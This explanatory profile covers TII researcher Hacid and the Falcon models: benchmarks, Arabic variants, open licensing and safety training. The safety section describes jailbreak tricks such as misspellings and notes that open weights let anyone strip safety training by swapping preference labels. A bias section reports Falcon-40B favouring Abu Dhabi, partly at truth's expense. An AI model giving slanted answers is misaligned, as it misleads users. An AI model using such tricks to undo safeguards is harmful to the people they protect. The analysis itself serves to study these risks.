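Falcon-H1R 7B, from January 2026, is a reasoning model, so it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It can also attempt a problem several times and use a method called DeepConf to drop attempts in which its own confidence scores are low. This saves computation but doesn't remove attempts that are confident and wrong. In the Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), Hacid said the model matches or beats reasoning models two to seven times its size and called its reasoning "frontier-level".

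The coding results in Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R* give some support to the first claim. Falcon-H1R scored 34% on a test of programming problems, against 33.4% for Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model more than four times as large. The 0.6-point difference is best read as a tie, which is still a good result for the smaller model. Falcon-H1R also produced text nearly twice as fast as Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter model. These are TII's own figures, and neither rival was among the strongest models of the time, so the results do not support the word "frontier".

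### Arabic models and who tests them

Falcon-H1 Arabic came out in the same month. TII trained it on about 300 billion additional tokens, an almost equal mix of Arabic, English and other material (Hugging Face, *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*, 2026). The researchers added more text in regional dialects because Egyptian and Gulf Arabic, for example, are quite different from the formal standard language. They then trained the models on instructions and on pairs of answers, teaching them to favour the better answer in each pair. The two larger versions accept up to 256,000 tokens at a time, but TII warned that results may worsen near the limit.

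| Test | Subject | 3B | 7B | 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard | General tasks | 62% | 72% | 75% |
| 3LM, questions from Arabic sources | Science | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| ArabCulture | Arab culture | 62% | about 80% | about 80% |
| AraDice | Dialects and culture | about 50% | mid-50s | about 53% |

The largest version, at 34B parameters, beat Meta's 70B Llama 3.3 on the leaderboard's tests. TII credited the hybrid design, the data and the later training. The comparison cannot separate their effects, because Llama is a general model that Meta did not train specially for Arabic. TII would have to train an attention-only model on the same data to find out what the hybrid design adds. Size helped more with science than with culture and dialects, where the 34B version did no better than the 7B version.

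TII ran all these tests itself, and said that its leaderboard scores usually differ from the official ones by less than a point. Its researchers, including Hacid, also built 3LM and helped Hugging Face and the Arabic AI community 2A2I set up the leaderboard. ArabCulture comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and AraDice from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, so the results on these two tests are the better check. Falcon has the most room to improve on AraDice.

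In October 2026, TII released three more specialised models, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Falcon-Emirati adapts the 7-billion-parameter Arabic model to the Emirati dialect. Hacid said the earlier model could recognise the words of a phrase in the dialect but miss the speaker's meaning. TII trained the new model on Emirati material, texts in standard Arabic about Emirati culture, and artificial examples based on language resources for the dialect.

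It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry, and beat all the open models in the comparison. TII's Hugging Face account had presented Alyah in January, so the institute appears to have created both the test and the model. That may be hard to avoid for a dialect with few speakers, but someone outside TII would need to confirm the result.

Falcon-ASR transcribes speech in six language varieties, including standard Arabic and Emirati. It has 1.6 billion parameters, and TII reported that it did better on Emirati speech than a model with 30 billion. It also timestamps each word, which is useful for subtitles. Falcon OCR Arabic extracts text, tables and formulas from images of documents.

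### His part in the later models

Hacid is the last author of the Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba papers and of the article on Falcon-H1 Arabic. In computer science, the last place often goes to the group's leader. That leader typically chooses projects, hires people and secures computing time, and may also contribute ideas or edit the paper. The Falcon Mamba paper does not list individual contributions, so it is not evidence that he made a particular design choice or wrote a particular piece of code.

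Hacid deserves credit for the centre's direction since 2024. Under him, TII concentrated on small models, took the risk of training one without attention, and then moved to hybrids. He has defended these choices in public in terms similar to those in his review on edge devices. Others did most of the technical work, including Jingwei Zuo, the first author on Falcon Mamba, and Basma El Amel Boussaha, the first author on Falcon-H1 Arabic. He also partly inherited the focus on small models, since the first Falcon team had already built one with 7 billion parameters.

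Hacid still works on search, as he did at Bell Labs. *RELOOP* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), on which he is fourth of five authors, presents a method for answering questions that require evidence from several texts, tables and databases. He is also an honorary professor at Macquarie University in Australia.

In November 2026 he was still chief researcher of AIDRC, according to Al Bayan's *الابتكارات البحثية الإماراتية تعزز القدرات الوطنية في مجال الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). He is also responsible for a broad range of AI projects beyond Falcon, according to Inc. Arabia's *Gamechangers* (2026). He told the Emirati news agency WAM that TII's collaboration with the chip company NVIDIA had led to the Middle East's first joint laboratory for AI and robotics. The laboratory works on new AI models, robotics platforms and humanoid robots. TII and NVIDIA also cooperate on language models. An NVIDIA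 engineer leads the company's technical work with TII on generative AI and has published a guide to building Falcon-H1's hybrid design into NVIDIA's training software, according to NVIDIA's *Mireille Fares* page.

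## Public views on open release, safety and control of AI

Hacid often publicly supports open AI models, which anyone can download and run. He made his fullest case for them in November 2024, when TII held an open-source AI summit in Abu Dhabi. Combs reports in *In Abu Dhabi, proponents of open-source AI development make their case* that Hacid said AI is for everyone and "shouldn't be controlled by a handful of people".

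### Why he favours open models

Hacid argued at the summit that users of open systems, unlike users of closed ones, know what happens inside the system and where their data goes, and can adapt the system to their own problems.

His strongest point is about data. A hospital that runs Falcon on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone. He is also right about adapting models, since anyone with a model's parameters can train it further. Knowing what happens inside a model is much harder. Falcon 2 consists of 11 billion numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. The summary of a talk hosted by TIB, a German research library, includes the same objection, that users of open weights can't read the code, debug it or modify it precisely.

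In spring 2024, Hacid told Analytics India Magazine that keeping models open takes a lot of money and that not everyone will be able to do it. He said Mistral, for example, had started open and no longer was. That was an exaggeration, because Mistral kept some models closed but had just released a large one for download. TII had more secure funding. It set up a Falcon Foundation with $300 million to support open models, according to GFCC, a federation of competitiveness councils.

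His point about money weakens his point about control, because if only a few governments and companies can pay for training, they still decide which languages a model learns and whether there will be a next version. Users do gain independence for the copy they already have, since nobody can raise its price or switch it off.

The government also had its own reasons for giving Falcon away. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads the Abu Dhabi council that funded it, reasoned that a better reputation for the UAE would be enough of a benefit, according to a magazine article on Readly (2024). In a single statement in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, Hacid called access to AI "a right for everyone" and open source a "strategic differentiator" for TII. The two motives are compatible for now, but the strategic one could fade if open models stopped attracting attention.

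### Misuse of released models

A company that runs a closed model can block an abusive user or withdraw the model, but a developer can do neither once others have downloaded copies. Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* (2024) lists fake intimate images and election interference as possible misuses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says in Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Generative AI* that open models contribute far more than closed ones to the spread of pornographic deepfakes. He still supports public funding for open models. He proposes audits before release and legal duties for the companies that host models, since he expects most people to use a model through a host.

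A search of Hacid's interviews and talks found no direct reply to this objection. The organisers of *Open Source AI*, an AI for Good session with him and Aaraj, promised an account of how Falcon's creators reduce the risks, but their description names no measures. The closest thing to a reply is in the summary of a New Stack podcast with him, *How Training Data Differentiates Falcon, the LLM from the UAE*, which presents TII's open approach as a way to give the community more understanding and control of AI. More people examining a model may well find more of its faults, but finding a fault does not take the model away from someone exploiting it.

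A better defence would be that Falcon adds little to the danger. Other developers have released stronger models, so someone planning a fraud would lose almost nothing if Falcon disappeared. The search found no sign that Hacid has made this argument, which would also no longer hold if TII caught up with the leading developers.

### How open is Falcon?

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 (BigDATAwire, 2024). It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it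 cannot legally share, but must describe it. The Abu Dhabi Media Office presented TII's summit as part of the discussion that followed this definition, so the definition is a fair standard for Falcon.

TII has changed its terms several times:

| Model | Date of terms | Licence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Falcon models | May 2023 | TII's own | Royalties on commercial use |
| Falcon-40B, revised terms | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | No limits on purpose |
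| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | TII's own | Use policy; hosting services may need a separate licence |
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | TII's own | Use policy |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | TII's own | Use policy |

The royalties appear in the original licence from TII (2023). TII replaced it for Falcon-40B with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute*, Open Future criticises TII for then releasing Falcon-180B under terms that break the open-source standard while still promoting it as open.

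The Falcon 2 licence from TII (2024) adapts Apache 2.0. Users pay nothing and may modify the model, sell products made with it and pass it on. However, they must follow a use policy and impose it on anyone who receives the model from them. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Falcon 2 (2024) has four bans:

- breaking any applicable law
- exploiting or harming minors or other living beings
- generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
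- defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others.

Most people would accept the aims of these rules, but the rules are incompatible with use "for any purpose". They could also prohibit more than they seem to. The ban on disparaging others might cover a harsh review, and where criticising the government is illegal, the first ban covers that too. TII can change the policy later, and users must follow the latest version. The policy does little to stop determined abusers, since TII cannot see what someone does with a copy at home.

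Falcon 2 also falls short on code and data. In its licence, TII defines the "source" form of a work to include software code and training datasets, but says it is releasing Falcon 2 in "Object form only", which means the trained model and not the source. Hacid himself argued, as acting chief researcher, that open-source AI has to go beyond sharing weights and open up the training code and data, according to TFiR's *UAE is building an open source GenAI model called Falcon*.

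TII has still disclosed more than many developers. It published 600 billion tokens of the web text behind the first models and described Falcon 2's training in a technical report. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Falcon among the models that "would probably pass" if their developers changed the legal terms, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral fail. The Initiative does not specify which Falcon model its volunteers examined, and it stresses that these results are not certifications.

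In September 2026, another Abu Dhabi institute, IFM, went much further. It released six models called K2 Horizon with their training data, code, methods and intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). Researchers can use these to retrace the training and try to reproduce the results. The largest model has 375 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the largest Falcon-H1. IFM's founder, Eric Xing, wanted to show that open models can perform competitively. The release makes it harder to argue that a developer in Abu Dhabi must keep its training data and code private to build a good model, although TII may have legal or commercial reasons to do so.

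The newest Falcon terms the search found, TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Falcon 3 (2024), contain the same four bans as the Falcon 2 policy. The search found no licence text for the hybrid models of 2025 and 2026, so their terms may differ. Hacid described Falcon-H1R as open source, according to Aletihad, but Inc. Arabia calls Falcon "open-weight", which is more accurate for the models whose terms are known.

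### Safety as a matching of values

Hacid spoke about safety at the 2024 AI Governance Day, an event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communication technology. He said a safe system has to be "mapped to some human values", which are difficult to define. According to ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he also stressed continuous control and verification and asked people to be patient and work together until safety research matures.

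A few months later he was the last author of a paper with a much more confident title, *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (Alami, Almansoori and colleagues, 2024). The team tried to make Falcon 2 safer with preference optimization, the same kind of training on pairs of answers that TII later used for Falcon-H1 Arabic. They used 47,077 examples from a public dataset, each with a prompt, a safer answer and a less safe answer.

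The best-known version of the method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each example, the program calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(β log [*P*(*s*) / *P*₀(*s*)] − β log [*P*(*u*) / *P*₀(*u*)])

*P*(*s*) is the probability that the model gives the safer answer, *P*(*u*) is the probability that it gives the less safe one, and *P*₀ is the same probability in the frozen copy. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how much weight changes from the frozen copy get.

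With β = 1, the two models are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, the difference between their logs is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the safer answer twice as likely and the other answer half as likely, the difference becomes log 2 − log ½ = 1.39, σ(1.39) is 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

None of this requires a written definition of "safe", but the difficulty Hacid had described moves into the data, because the model learns the judgements of whoever labelled the answers. Alami and colleagues did need a definition for the tests, so they counted an answer as safe unless it fell into one of six categories: crime, hate speech, drugs and other controlled substances, sexual content, self-harm, and weapons. Under this definition, a false but polite answer about medicine would count as safe.

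### What the training achieved

Alami and colleagues trained eleven versions of Falcon 2, each with a different loss function. They tested the models on about 14,000 prompts that might draw out harmful answers and 31,000 that use tricks, such as misspelled words or a misleading ending, to get around safety training. Meta's Llama Guard 3 program classified the answers as safe or unsafe. The combined safety score rose from 57.64% to 99.90%.

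The table gives the original and three of the new versions. The average covers six general tests, including the two shown.

| Version | Answers rated safe | Tricks that worked | Following instructions | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.42% | 45.60% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 29.8% |
| Safe-IPO | 99.87% | 0.07% | 27.4% | 0.5% | 27.4% |
| Safe-rDPO | 99.86% | 0.06% | 38.7% | 0.2% | 29.9% |
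| Safe-NCA | 97.97% | 3.47% | 37.1% | 1.5% | 30.2% |

Alami and colleagues warned of a loss of general ability, especially in mathematics. But the original model could hardly do the mathematics test, so its score could not fall far. The clearest loss is in following instructions, where Safe-IPO's score fell by more than a quarter. They recommended Safe-NCA as the best balance, but Safe-rDPO looks like the better choice for safety, since its average score is only 0.3 points lower and almost sixty times fewer tricks worked against it.

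The improvement is too large to be a measurement error, but 99.9% is less reassuring than it sounds. Alami and colleagues ran the tests themselves and used Llama Guard as the only judge, so any harmful answer it missed counted as safe. Refusals also counted as safe. Models trained heavily on safety may refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, but the team did not test the new versions for this.

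They also did not test whether the safety training survives when users retrain the model, which matters more for an open model than for a closed one. There is good reason to think it does not, because someone with the parameters can take the same public examples, swap the labels and train the model to prefer the less safe answers. Safety can also weaken by accident when a company retrains a model for another purpose and includes no examples of refusals.

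The main difficulty in Hacid's position is that he values open models because users can adapt them, but this also lets users remove the safety training. Preference optimization is worth doing because it can make a released model safer for people who use it unmodified. But it can't be "all you need", as the paper's title puts it, against people who want to cause harm. Hacid's call for continuous verification is closer to the truth, though for an open model the checks would have to continue after release, when TII no longer controls the copies. He also told Capacity that Falcon 3's extra training had contributed to safety improvements, but the article gives no scores.

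### Bias towards Abu Dhabi

In June 2023, a Falcon chatbot offered to tell a user about Abu Dhabi, which he had not mentioned. He then tested Falcon-40B-Instruct, the version of Falcon-40B trained to follow instructions, and published the results in Weights & Biases' *Falcon-Instruct-40b* (2023). He asked it 40 questions about each of 14 places, on subjects such as political controversies and inequality, and repeated each question five times. He blanked out the place names in the answers and had an OpenAI model rate each answer as positive, negative or neutral.

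Abu Dhabi had the lowest share of negative answers, followed by Dubai. One possible cause was the chatbot's standing instructions, which mentioned that an institute in Abu Dhabi had built it. The author replaced Abu Dhabi in the instructions with other places and repeated the test, but Abu Dhabi's rank hardly changed.

This is decent evidence that the model gave more favourable answers about Abu Dhabi, but weak evidence that anyone intended it to. Abu Dhabi and Dubai were the only cities on the list, and a city may attract fewer negative answers than a country such as Russia, whose government fights wars. The author did not test other companies' models, which may show the same pattern if it comes from ordinary web text. He listed several of these limits himself and drew no conclusion about the cause. Narayanan goes further in his interview with the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, saying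 that Falcon 40B favours the government, "sometimes to the detriment of the truth", though he gives no example.

Hacid did not lead the work on Falcon-40B, and the search found no reply from him to either criticism. Speaking about bias in general, according to TFiR, he said that open development reduces bias in data by bringing in diverse perspectives, and that the Falcon Foundation aims to include many viewpoints. He also acknowledged a risk of censorship. That risk is real, because a developer who removes biased material has to decide which opinions count as bias.

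Outside viewpoints help only if they are used in training, and TII decides what goes into the official models. Users can retrain their own copies, but they won't correct a slant they don't know about. Publishing the full training data and the code that filters it, as IFM did for K2 Horizon, would let outsiders check whether anyone had removed criticism of the government. Repeating the 2023 test on the models TII has released under Hacid, with other companies' models for comparison, would take less work.

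### Regulation and national capability

In the spring 2024 interview, Hacid told Analytics India Magazine that rules limiting access to data could delay the development of AI. This was the only remark by him on regulation that the search found. It reflects a developer's practical concern and doesn't show whether he would support rules on safety. In the same interview he discussed the goal of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He thought it would need systems that make sense of images, sound and other data as well as text. The search found no statement from him on catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of a very capable system, though he may have discussed them elsewhere.

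By 2026 he was putting more weight on efficiency and national capability. He told Inc. Arabia that the next phase of AI "will be defined by efficiency and accountability". He said that for the region this means being able to adapt and govern AI systems independently while working with others. He also argued that efficient models reduce dependence on foreign platforms and help local startups. In January, according to the Technology Innovation Institute, he had said that Falcon-H1 Arabic showed the institute's ability to build "sovereign AI capabilities".

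Hacid had already talked in 2024 about the UAE moving from buying technology to producing and exporting it. But "sovereign" capability is a different goal from AI that no small group controls, because a government can be independent of American companies and still keep control of AI within a small group at home. Open release helps reconcile the two goals, because people in other countries can run and change Falcon without TII's help, although they still depend on TII for the next version.

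Accountability is the less developed half of Hacid's 2026 message, as he has not explained in these interviews who should answer for a model's mistakes, or to whom. A practical start for Falcon would be to publish safety results for each new model and let people outside TII run the tests.
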